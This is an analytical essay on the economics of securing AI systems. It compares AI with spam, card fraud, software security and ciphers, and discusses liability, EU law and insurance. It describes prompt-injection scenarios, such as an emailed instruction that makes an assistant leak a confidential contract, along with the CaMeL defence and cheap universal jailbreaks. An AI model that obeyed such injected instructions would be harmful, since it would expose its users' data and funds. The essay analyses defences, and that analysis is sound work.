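An assistant that reads incoming emails, searches private documents and sends replies has all three properties. A stranger could email it an instruction to find a confidential contract and send it back. If the assistant couldn't send anything, the instruction would achieve little. Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three if it is supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

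Approving an agent's actions takes up some of the time the agent is supposed to save. Suppose an agent saves an employee an hour a day but asks for approval 40 times, and the employee spends 30 seconds on each request. The approvals take 20 minutes, a third of the time saved. The employee can get those minutes back by approving everything without reading it, but then the safeguard no longer works.

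Google DeepMind has explored a way to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. CaMeL, which its researchers developed with colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich in 2025, uses two language models and some conventional software. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived today. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
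2. The second model reads the invoice and extracts the two numbers. It has no access to tools, so it can't take any action itself.
3. The conventional software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, it checks whether the security rules allow that data to be used in that way.

If the invoice contained a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails, the instruction would have no effect, because the program has no step that forwards emails. The invoice could still contain a thief's account number. But the software tracks that the number came from an untrusted email, so a rule could require the user to confirm any payment to a new account.

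These guarantees come from the way the system is built and hold even if the second model is easy to fool. But the agent completes fewer tasks with this protection. On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks such as managing email and bank accounts, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, while an unprotected system completed 84%. Someone also has to write the security rules, and rules that are too strict will keep interrupting the user.

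Developers can also withhold a risky feature from most customers. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It therefore gave only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions at first, and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. It also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high-risk.

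These measures cost OpenAI money. It gives up sales of the restricted functions, and it says that the monitoring it added to detect unauthorised actions by Astra itself takes significant compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, required stronger safeguards at this level. Because the policy played a large part in the decision, as was also the case with Anthropic's classifiers, these safeguards are weak evidence of what profit alone would have achieved.

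### Do most businesses need a robust model?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most businesses can manage without a robust model. They support this with a simple calculation of when the savings from resisting attacks outweigh the cost of its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Let r be the cost of a mistake under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Raff and his co-authors assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles ordinary inputs. Their equation then implies that the robust model is worth having if it lowers accuracy by less than

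r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p).

The table shows this limit for a model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs from attackers | Cost of a mistake under attack, compared with an ordinary one | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | The same | 0.95 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | The same | 0.01 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as high | 0.9 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times as high | 8.6 points |

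The best defences for image classifiers usually lower accuracy by several percentage points, so they would be a poor choice in the first three cases. The last case might describe a lender that loses little from ordinary mistakes but loses the whole loan when a criminal fools the model. Raff and his co-authors agree that robustness can be worthwhile when the two costs differ this much.

The calculation overstates the value of robust models, because real defences still fail against many attacks. Including the cost of training would make a robust model even less attractive. But, like the Gordon–Loeb model, the calculation treats the share of attacks as fixed. A model that always fails will probably attract more attacks, which would make robustness more valuable than the table suggests.

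Raff and his co-authors recommend cheaper measures for most companies. A company can require a credit card before anyone uses its model, add handwritten rules, or have staff check a random sample of the model's decisions. It can also retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. They cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it. Secrecy and regular changes can therefore give even a fragile model some protection.

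They then examined eight published cases and found two situations in which robust models are especially useful: after a thief has stolen the model or its training data, and when customers run the model on their own computers, where an attacker can study it. In one case, researchers took apart an antivirus program and found text that it associated with safe software. When they added this text to malicious files, the program classified the files as harmless. Open-weight language models are in a similar position, since anyone can examine them for weaknesses.

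The paper's case studies involve narrow systems such as spam filters, translation services and face recognition. A company can add checks to such a system because it knows in advance what the system should do. General-purpose agents are different because customers want them to handle unfamiliar material and take many kinds of action. An agent that may read only approved websites and must ask before every purchase is safer but much less useful.

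Developers have a reason to keep paying for robustness even if such restrictions prevent nearly all theft, because the restrictions also make their products less valuable. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of agents a year and protects them with a system like CaMeL. If its revenue fell in proportion to the tasks its agents could no longer complete, it would lose about $83 million a year. It would be better off spending any smaller amount each year on a model robust enough not to need the restrictions.

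This incentive doesn't necessarily make customers safer, because developers may use each improvement to justify giving agents more freedom, and each successful attack could then do more damage.

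## What happened when spam, card fraud and insecure software became expensive?

The profit argument predicts that criminals will find weaknesses in AI systems, losses will grow, and companies with money at stake will pay for defences. Email providers, card companies and Microsoft have already been through this for twenty years or more, so we can see how much security they got. This section also covers cryptography, which Gleave gives as an example of defenders winning outright.

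### Spam filters

Spam is the closest match to AI, because modern spam filters are machine-learning classifiers and people earn a living by getting past them.

Most of the cost of spam falls on the people who receive it. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants who used them took in about $200 million worldwide, so they imposed about $100 of costs for every dollar they collected.

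A single recipient can do little except delete spam, but an email provider sees the mail of millions of people and can notice when the same advertisement reaches thousands of them. Users who report spam also constantly give the provider new training examples. Providers' spending on fighting spam is hard to separate from the general cost of running an email service. Rao and Reiley say only that the $20 billion would have been much higher without private investment in anti-spam technology.

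Some defences worked by making spam more expensive to send. Providers began blocking network addresses known for sending spam, and spammers responded by sending from hijacked home computers and stolen email accounts. MIT CSAIL's *The economics of spam*, a set of lecture notes, points out that these workarounds cost money, which matters because spam is profitable only if sending it is extremely cheap.

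According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. (Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money.) If Gmail blocked exactly 99.9% of spam, about 14 million spam emails would still get through every day.

These are Google's own figures, and nobody can count spam that neither the filter nor the user recognises. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, Google said that a new language model blocked 20% more spam than before. A filter that already caught 99.9% of all spam could not have caught 20% more, so the two claims must count spam differently. Google also said that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier, which is somewhat better evidence of progress because it depends on what people saw.

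Attackers keep adapting. Google says that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. Some criminals have also stopped sending mass email and instead write to one carefully chosen victim, often pretending to be a supplier with an unpaid invoice. According to Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, victims of this fraud, known as business email compromise, told the FBI they lost $2.9 billion in 2023, or about $137,000 per complaint. Such an email may contain no link or attachment, and nobody else receives a copy, so a filter has few signs of fraud to detect.

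Prompt injection could follow the same course. Developers can train classifiers on attacks that appear in large numbers, but a criminal who wants one law firm's files needs to send only one email. A spam filter's mistakes also do unusually little harm. A wrongly blocked message waits in the spam folder, and most people ignore the junk that gets through. But an AI agent that reads a malicious message may act on it before a person sees it.

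### Cash machines and the burden of proof

In the early years of cash machines, banks in different countries used similar technology under different rules. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson, compared the results. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible.

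American banks suffered much less fraud. They also spent less on security than the European banks, but used the money more effectively. A later paper by Anderson and Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), suggests that British bank staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson adds that many security systems exist as much to shift blame as to reduce risk. A bank might buy an expensive system because it helps win arguments with customers. Companies that buy AI security products to satisfy an auditor may have a similar motive.

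British banks had the larger security budget but the worse results, apparently because someone else paid for their mistakes. This suggests that the size of a security budget can be a poor measure of progress, although the comparison covers only a few countries, and their banks may have differed in other ways.

### Payment cards

Banks and merchants bear most losses from stolen card details. In 2014 card-issuing banks paid 62% and merchants paid 38%, according to ATM Marketplace. They could also prevent much of this fraud by replacing cards and terminals and refusing suspicious payments. They paid for PINs, encryption, statistical models that look for unusual purchases, and chips. A chip calculates a new code for each purchase, whereas a magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy.

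The Nilson Report, a trade publication, estimates worldwide losses from card fraud. The 2010 figures are from PYMNTS's *U.S. Leads the World in Credit Card Fraud, states The Nilson Report*. The 2015 figures are from the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $21.84 Billion in 2015* (2016), the 2022 figures are from its *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023*, and the rest are from its *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026).

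| Year | Card fraud losses | Total card volume | Loss per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $7.6 billion | about $17 trillion | 4.46 cents |
| 2015 | $21.8 billion | $31.3 trillion | 6.97 cents |
| 2022 | $33.5 billion | about $49 trillion | 6.81 cents |
| 2024 | $33.4 billion | $51.9 trillion | 6.43 cents |
| 2030 (forecast) | $41.1 billion | $70.7 trillion | 5.8 cents |

The loss rate peaked at 7.2 cents in 2016, according to Payments Dive, and has fallen slowly since. But it was still 44% higher in 2024 than in 2010, despite fourteen more years of investment by the companies that bore the losses. The industry forecasts another small improvement in the rate, but larger total losses as people use their cards more.

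Chips reduced fraud where thieves had relied on copying cards. Security Magazine (2011) reported that American banks and merchants had balked at the cost of switching to chips. By 2014 the United States was losing 12.75 cents to fraud per $100, compared with 3.73 cents in the rest of the world, and the Nilson Report's publisher mainly blamed the lack of chips. From October 2015, the card networks generally made whichever side had not adopted chips, the bank or the merchant, pay for counterfeit fraud, and American companies switched. The 2024 figures imply a loss of about 10.2 cents in the United States and 5.1 cents elsewhere, so the American rate fell from more than three times the rate elsewhere to about twice.

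Part of the gap closed because losses rose outside the United States. Anderson wrote that Europe's chip cards diverted fraud without stopping it. Britain had switched to chip cards by 2006, but King's *Future of US Fraud in Post EMV Environment* (2019) reports that British losses rose from 7.4 pence per £100 in 2010 to 8.4 pence in 2015, before falling to 7.0 pence in 2017. Across the euro payments area, the rate rose slightly between 2012 and 2016, to 4.1 cents per €100, according to the ECB's *Fifth report on card fraud* (2018).

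Much of the remaining fraud is online, where the merchant can't check the chip. In Australia, online purchases from overseas merchants make up 3% of card spending but 52% of card fraud, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. Fraudsters also persuade cardholders to make payments themselves. Chain Store Age's *Visa* (2026) reports that such scams are now the largest category of consumer payment fraud.

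Some defences reduce crime instead of diverting it to other targets. The TaoSecurity excerpts describe a study of Lojack, a tracking device that owners could have hidden in their cars. Once enough owners in a city had one, car theft fell sharply, because trading in stolen cars had become too dangerous. Thieves couldn't pick out the unprotected cars, whereas they can see which shops lack a chip reader. Developers who quietly monitor their models for criminal use may get some of the same benefit, since an attacker can't tell which requests will lead to a ban or an investigation.

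Card companies have stopped well short of eliminating fraud because stricter checks can also drive away honest customers. Suppose a new identity check halved the 2024 loss rate, saving 3.2 cents per $100, but made one honest customer in a thousand abandon a purchase. Merchants would lose 10 cents of sales per $100. If a third of that was profit, the check would cost about as much as it saved. The lost profit is a robustness tax, and when fraud losses are already below 0.1%, a small tax is enough to make further protection unprofitable.

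### Does fraud grow where banks don't pay?

Moore argues that the cash-machine pattern still holds. He divides the crimes reported to the FBI into those for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay, such as card fraud, and those for which the victim usually pays, such as fake investments. In 2023, reported losses were $628 million in the first group and at least $9.7 billion in the second.

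Moore also describes losing $789.99 to a false payment request on PayPal. PayPal closed his complaint within 18 minutes because he had approved the payment, and his bank also refused to refund him. He thinks a faster response would probably have stopped the payment, which took more than a day to clear, but PayPal had no financial reason to hurry.

The FBI figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a cardholder who gets a refund has little reason to complain to the FBI. Victims reported only $174 million in card and cheque fraud to it in 2023, but the Nilson Report puts losses on American cards that year at $14.32 billion, about 80 times as much. The Nilson figure alone exceeds the total for Moore's second group. His figures may therefore mainly reflect which victims file complaints.

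The growth of particular crimes is more informative. Reported losses from investment fraud tripled to $4.6 billion between 2021 and 2023. Moore suggests that criminals may prefer crimes whose losses no bank has to cover, although cryptocurrency has also made investment fraud easier. If he is right, AI companies may protect the transactions they have promised to refund, while attackers turn to customers without that promise.

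### Microsoft and insecure software

Software makers had much weaker incentives to improve security than card companies did, because their customers suffered most of the damage from a flaw. Anderson argued in 2001 that it was rational for a company like Microsoft to release a product quickly and secure it later. People wanted the operating system with the most programs, so an early lead could decide the whole market. Strict security would have made Windows harder to write programs for, and so less attractive to the outside programmers Microsoft needed.

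The damage also spread beyond customers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop them being used to attack Amazon. Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, blamed part of the internet's insecurity on diffuse liability for attacks.

In 2001 two programs called Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's web server software and infected hundreds of thousands of computers. Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on Trustworthy Computing, telling them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and review their code, at a reported cost of about $100 million. Microsoft was profitable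 and its customers were threatening to leave, so its response largely fits the profit argument.

Anderson had doubted that searching for flaws would be enough. He imagined a version of Windows with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. If M is the average time needed to find a given bug, a defender who tests for T hours has found it with probability

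1 − e^(−T/M).

With 10 million hours of testing a year, the defender finds about 10,000 bugs in the first year, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require ten times as much testing.) For a 90% chance, the defender would need to test for about 230 years.

Anderson thought it would be better to change programmers' tools, since one change might remove thousands of similar bugs at once, or to keep the part of the system that has to be secure small enough to check thoroughly. Microsoft made several changes of the first kind. From 2004, for example, Windows could stop a computer from running instructions stored in memory meant only for data, which blocked a common method of attack.

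The prices of exploits, or working methods for attacking software, suggest that these efforts helped. Zerodium, a company that bought exploits to resell to governments, offered $1 million in 2015 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and $2 million in 2019. Its highest offer for a Windows exploit doubled to $1 million in 2019. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit. These were advertised prices, and they also rose because phones hold more secrets and governments have more money to spend. Still, if good exploits were easy to find, competition among sellers would lower the price.

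By comparison, FAR.AI estimated that universal jailbreaks for two leading AI models cost less than $300 each. Both models are commercial products from wealthy companies, but their protection in 2026 looks more like that of Windows before the memo than that of a modern phone.

Microsoft's spending on security has not kept out every attacker. Hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into its systems in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed an "inadequate" security culture (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*).

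### Companies that expect attackers to ignore them

Murphy and Stone focus mainly on ordinary businesses, which benefit from better software only if they install it. They cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

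They call such businesses "trailing-edge organizations" and think the neglect may be calculated. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they never attack most vulnerable companies. Managers see few attacks and spend little on security, then increase the budget sharply after a successful attack.

Suppose a small company would pay a blackmailer $5,000, and an attack on it has a 10% chance of success. The attack is then worth $500 on average. If it takes a day of a hacker's time, worth $1,000, the hacker will choose a richer target. If AI reduces the cost to $50, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to increase their spending only after this has happened to them.

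This makes incentives less likely to lead to timely spending. The Gordon–Loeb model assumes that a company knows roughly how likely an attack is, but these companies base their estimates on a period when attacks needed skilled people. Companies that deploy AI agents could make the same mistake, because few criminals have used prompt injection so far.

Developers of closed AI models have an advantage over Microsoft because their customers don't have to install updates. When OpenAI retrains a model on its own computers, it can give all its customers the better version. Open-weight models are more like Windows, because people can keep using old copies after the maker has fixed a flaw.

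### Why ciphers became secure

For centuries people broke each other's ciphers. Gleave's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that in the Second World War both the Allies and Germany read many of the other side's messages. By 1999 cryptographers had also broken the 1975 Data Encryption Standard (DES), but its 2001 successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), still appears secure.

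Governments, armies and banks had the most to lose from a weak cipher, and a few specialists could design a better one. But DES and AES differ less than the dates suggest. DES has 56-bit keys, which allows about 72 million billion possible keys. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that a machine costing about $20 million could try them all and find the right one within a day. By 1998 a campaign group had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. The following year, with the help of volunteers' computers, it found one in less than a day.

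Experts had therefore described the main weakness of DES two decades earlier and estimated what it would cost to exploit. The remedy was also clear, since a longer key makes this attack harder. AES keys have at least 128 bits, and a machine that could try every DES key in a day would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key.

The US standards agency chose the new cipher through an open competition in which teams from around the world spent several years attacking each other's designs. Two Belgian researchers designed the winner. Governments had paid for decades of earlier work on making and breaking codes, which surely helped, but more money did not make the difference. The final step needed far less than the card industry's budget.

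The competitors did have a precise goal. Suppose an attacker A can submit any messages and see the results, without knowing whether they come from the cipher Eₖ, with its secret key k, or from a random rearrangement π of all possible outputs. A then has to guess which it is. The attacker's advantage is

| P(A guesses "cipher" when using Eₖ) − P(A guesses "cipher" when using π) |.

A cipher is secure in this sense if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can get an advantage noticeably above zero. Nobody has proved that AES meets this standard. People trust it because experts know exactly what would count as a successful attack and have searched for a practical one for 25 years without finding it.

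A precise goal can't be the whole explanation, though. Research on image classifiers also had one, and anyone could check whether an attack had worked, yet the best classifier still fails on about a quarter of the pictures.

The more important difference is that a cipher has a much narrower task than a chatbot. It only has to scramble a message so that the holder of the key can recover it, and its designers can choose any procedure that does this. The legitimate user also has a secret that the attacker lacks. A chatbot has to give useful answers to almost anything a stranger writes, with no secret key to separate honest customers from criminals. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to search, but adding parameters to a model doesn't make every attack exponentially harder.

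Even a perfect cipher protects only part of a system. The criminals who robbed British cash machines mostly exploited careless procedures and dishonest staff, so they didn't need to break the encryption. Similarly, an AI system could have one component as secure as AES and still act on a forged invoice.

### How AI compares with the four cases

Only cryptography produced something close to a permanent solution, and it did so for a narrow component.

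| | Who lost money | Who could fix it | How it turned out | Closest problem in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Mostly recipients | Email providers | Filters stop nearly all bulk spam, but targeted scams get through | Prompt injections sent in bulk |
| Payment cards | Mostly banks and merchants | The same companies | Losses of about 6 cents per $100 | Agents that make payments |
| Software | Mostly customers | Software makers, then customers who install updates | Expensive to attack where well protected, cheap elsewhere | Jailbreaks, and agents with access to private files |
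| Ciphers | Governments, banks and their customers | A few specialists | No practical attack on AES in 25 years | Limits enforced by ordinary software outside the model |

Payment cards are the most encouraging commercial case. Gleave's definition of "solved" allows a permanent loss of 10% on trades if nothing catastrophic happens, and card fraud takes less than 0.1%. By that standard, the card industry solved its problem long ago without making fraud impossible. A shopping agent with a spending limit could probably meet a similar standard, because a bank can cap each loss, reverse some payments and refund the customer. In the Nilson Report, *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* already mentions such agents as a new factor in card fraud.

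This approach depends on losses being small, frequent and easy to count. A bank learns within weeks whether a new rule has reduced fraud, and a few bad weeks won't ruin it. The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* (2025) reports that payment fraud of all kinds in Europe rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while the rate stayed at about 0.002%. Companies can tolerate that because their revenue grows too. The approach wouldn't work for a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon. A failure rate of 0.002% would be far too high if one failure could kill thousands of people, and there would be no earlier losses to learn from.

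Companies also responded slowly in the commercial cases, even when a good defence was available. Chip cards were already working in Europe while American companies put off paying for them, and the US share of world card losses rose from 44% in the mid-2000s to 48% in 2014. AI developers don't yet have a comparable defence for general-purpose models, so they would have to find one first, and could then also delay adopting it because of the cost.

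## Can liability and insurance make developers bear the cost?

American banks and shops adopted chip cards after the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud. AI has no comparable rule. For now, contracts determine who pays for most attacks on AI systems, and the largest developers' standard terms leave nearly all the loss with the customer.

### What developers promise their business customers

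Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses get Claude "as is", with no warranty that its answers are accurate. The terms limit Anthropic's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" and exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits or lost data. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent, as far as the law allows.

If a company paid $100,000 a year for Claude and lost $10 million to a prompt injection, it could recover at most $100,000, or 1% of its loss, even if an arbitrator blamed Anthropic. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a company that bore 5% or less of a loss would spend nothing on protection.

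But the cap applies to each customer separately. If the same attack hit 1,000 such customers and all had valid claims, Anthropic could owe $100 million. One repair to the model might protect all of them, so Anthropic still has some reason to fix widespread weaknesses.

Anthropic also gives customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost if an outsider sues them, but only for claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. If a prompt injection exposes patients' records and the patients sue the hospital, the indemnity doesn't cover the hospital. Customers must also defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's own inputs. An email with hidden instructions becomes part of the input when an assistant reads it, so Anthropic could argue that the customer must pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own, though an arbitrator might not accept that.

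OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, are blunter about agents: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must set suitable limits, watch their accounts and report payment errors to their bank. OpenAI offers a copyright indemnity, but customers can lose it if they switch off or ignore OpenAI's safety features. Its standard terms contain no promise to cover attacks. If they did, a similar condition would reward customers for taking precautions.

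The May 2025 version of OpenAI's main business agreement also capped most claims at twelve months' payments, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, a website that monitors companies' terms, the January 2026 version keeps the cap. The site's *Aggregate Liability Cap* quotes a similar limit in Google's terms for the Gemini API, through which programmers use Google's models.

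Customers get even less protection when they try new features, which have usually had the least exposure to attackers. Google Cloud caps its liability for most claims about preview features at $25,000 or less and gives no indemnity for them. OpenAI also excludes its test features from indemnities.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, and a developer confident in its model could offer a higher liability cap to win their business. But contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so someone hurt by a criminal using a jailbroken model, who never accepted a cap, has to rely on the law.

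### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't use a contract to escape this liability.

Several of the rules are well suited to attacks on AI. A maker stays fully liable to the victim even if a hacker also contributed to the harm. It can be liable for failing to provide security updates that were under its control. If the maker refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume the product was defective unless it proves otherwise. A developer can also be liable when its model is a defective component of another company's product.

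But the directive covers few of the losses that attackers have caused so far. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes data used for work and property used only for work. Someone might have a claim if a hidden instruction made an assistant delete their family photographs, but victims would need to claim under another law if it emptied their bank account or sent a law firm's files to a rival.

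A person injured by a criminal who used a jailbroken chatbot has suffered a kind of loss the directive covers. They would still have to show that the chatbot's help caused the injury, which is difficult if the criminal could have found the same instructions elsewhere. The developer could also point out that the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product.

Makers have a further defence if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. This defence would be hard to use for prompt injection in general, since OpenAI has said publicly that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. The defence might work for a completely new kind of attack. Member states may limit or remove it, so the outcome could depend on the country.

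Each state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for instance, approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, people there may have to rely on its older law, because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

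### Does the AI Act require robustness?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It specifically mentions adversarial examples and attempts to corrupt training data. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit decisions and medical devices.

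The EU has postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit |
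| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

*Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, an opinion article from the University of Edinburgh, argues that Article 15 sets an "impossibly high bar" if "resilient" has its ordinary meaning. The experiments with image classifiers and Go programs support this. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose model that resists every attack, so a literal reading would ban most high-risk uses of such models.

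A less literal reading is more likely, because Article 15 also requires security measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A hiring system could then comply if its maker had tested it properly and limited what an attacker could achieve. The duty would require careless companies to improve, but would not require any company to go beyond the best available defence.

The duty may also fall on a company that has little control over the model. If a recruitment company builds a hiring tool on a developer's language model and sells it under its own name, it is usually responsible for complying with Article 15. According to the University of Edinburgh article, such a product inherits any flaws in the underlying model. The recruitment company can't retrain a closed model to remove them, though it could switch to another developer.

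Developers have separate duties under the Act. If a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its provider must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, safeguards should also withstand pressure such as jailbreaking.

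These duties cover harm to outsiders that contracts do not. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. That would be more than enough to justify a serious testing programme. But the Act sets no maximum attack success rate, and a developer can document its tests carefully and still have an exploitable model.

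### American courts and the Illinois audits

American courts do not seem to have published a ruling yet on who pays when an attacker manipulates an AI system. The standard terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI require binding arbitration, which is normally private, so even a large dispute with a customer might end without a precedent.

The closest cases didn't involve an attacker. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the maker of Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The case later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

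Victims can also sue for negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard classifier costs $2 million a year and reduces the chance of a $100 million loss by 5 percentage points. It prevents $5 million in expected losses, so a developer without it looks negligent. If it reduced the chance by only 1 point, it would prevent $1 million, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

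This test counts losses to outsiders, unlike the developer's own profit calculation. It might make a developer adopt defences that its competitors already use. FAR.AI's finding that some leading models had kinds of weaknesses that other developers already defend against would help a plaintiff. But a court is unlikely to find a company negligent for failing to use a defence that nobody has invented, so fear of negligence claims gives developers less reason to fund new research than to adopt existing defences. American courts also often refuse to award damages in negligence cases for purely financial losses, which would exclude many thefts of data or money.

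Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Such an audit tests robustness only if the auditors attack the model themselves or examine the work of people who did. Auditors who only check whether a developer followed its own safety policy could approve a model that anyone can jailbreak in ten minutes, if the policy doesn't require the model to be more robust than that.

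If auditors did attack the models, every developer would probably fail a pass-or-fail test, since the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Scoring models by the time and money needed to find a jailbreak would be more informative, and would let buyers compare developers.

### How insurance could put a price on robustness

A single customer can rarely judge how robust a model is, but an insurer with thousands of customers could hire experts to attack it and use the results to set premiums. Let q be the chance of a successful attack in a year, L the insured loss, and m the insurer's margin for costs and profit. A simple premium is

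(1 + m) × q × L.

If L is $10 million, q is 2% and m is 30%, the premium is $260,000 a year. If a more robust model reduced q to 0.5%, the premium would fall to $65,000. A customer would have reason to pay up to $195,000 a year more for the robust model, even without understanding how it works. The developer could therefore recover some of the value of its security research, which is otherwise difficult because of the lemons problem.

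For this to work, insurers have to know q. They can estimate the risk of house fires from decades of claims, but few companies have reported losses from attacks on AI, and developers change their models every few months. Insurers also can't convert a tested attack success rate directly into a yearly chance of loss, because it doesn't include how often criminals will try.

Insurers also depend on most customers not making claims in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each company has a 1% chance of being successfully attacked each year. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. But if all the companies use the same model, in the worst case there is a 1% chance each year that one new attack will hit all of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer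 would need to be able to pay $10 billion instead of about $130 million.

Insurance may cover a customer's loss without making the developer pay. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but it gets no stronger rights than the customer had. Anthropic's twelve-month cap would therefore limit the insurer's claim too. The insurer could still influence the developer by charging the developer's customers higher premiums.

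### What insurers did in 2026

Insurers began by limiting their own exposure to AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and damaged property, and companies usually insure against data theft through separate cyber policies, so these clauses don't necessarily remove that cover.

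Other insurers saw a new market, and in 2025 some at Lloyd's of London started to offer a policy, developed by a company called Armilla, for AI tools that perform worse than expected. It could pay out, for example, if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. A drop in accuracy is a useful standard for ordinary faults but a poor one for attacks, which can be very costly without visibly changing a chatbot's average accuracy.

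The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, comes closer to insuring robustness. It combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1, which requires adversarial testing, including tests of prompt injection. In early 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 certification. This gives a company a direct financial reason to test its agents for weaknesses before criminals exploit them. However, the certificate applies to the agent a company sells, which may rely on another developer's model.

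No public data seems to show how much a better test result lowers a premium. Without a meaningful discount, a company would do just enough to pass the test.

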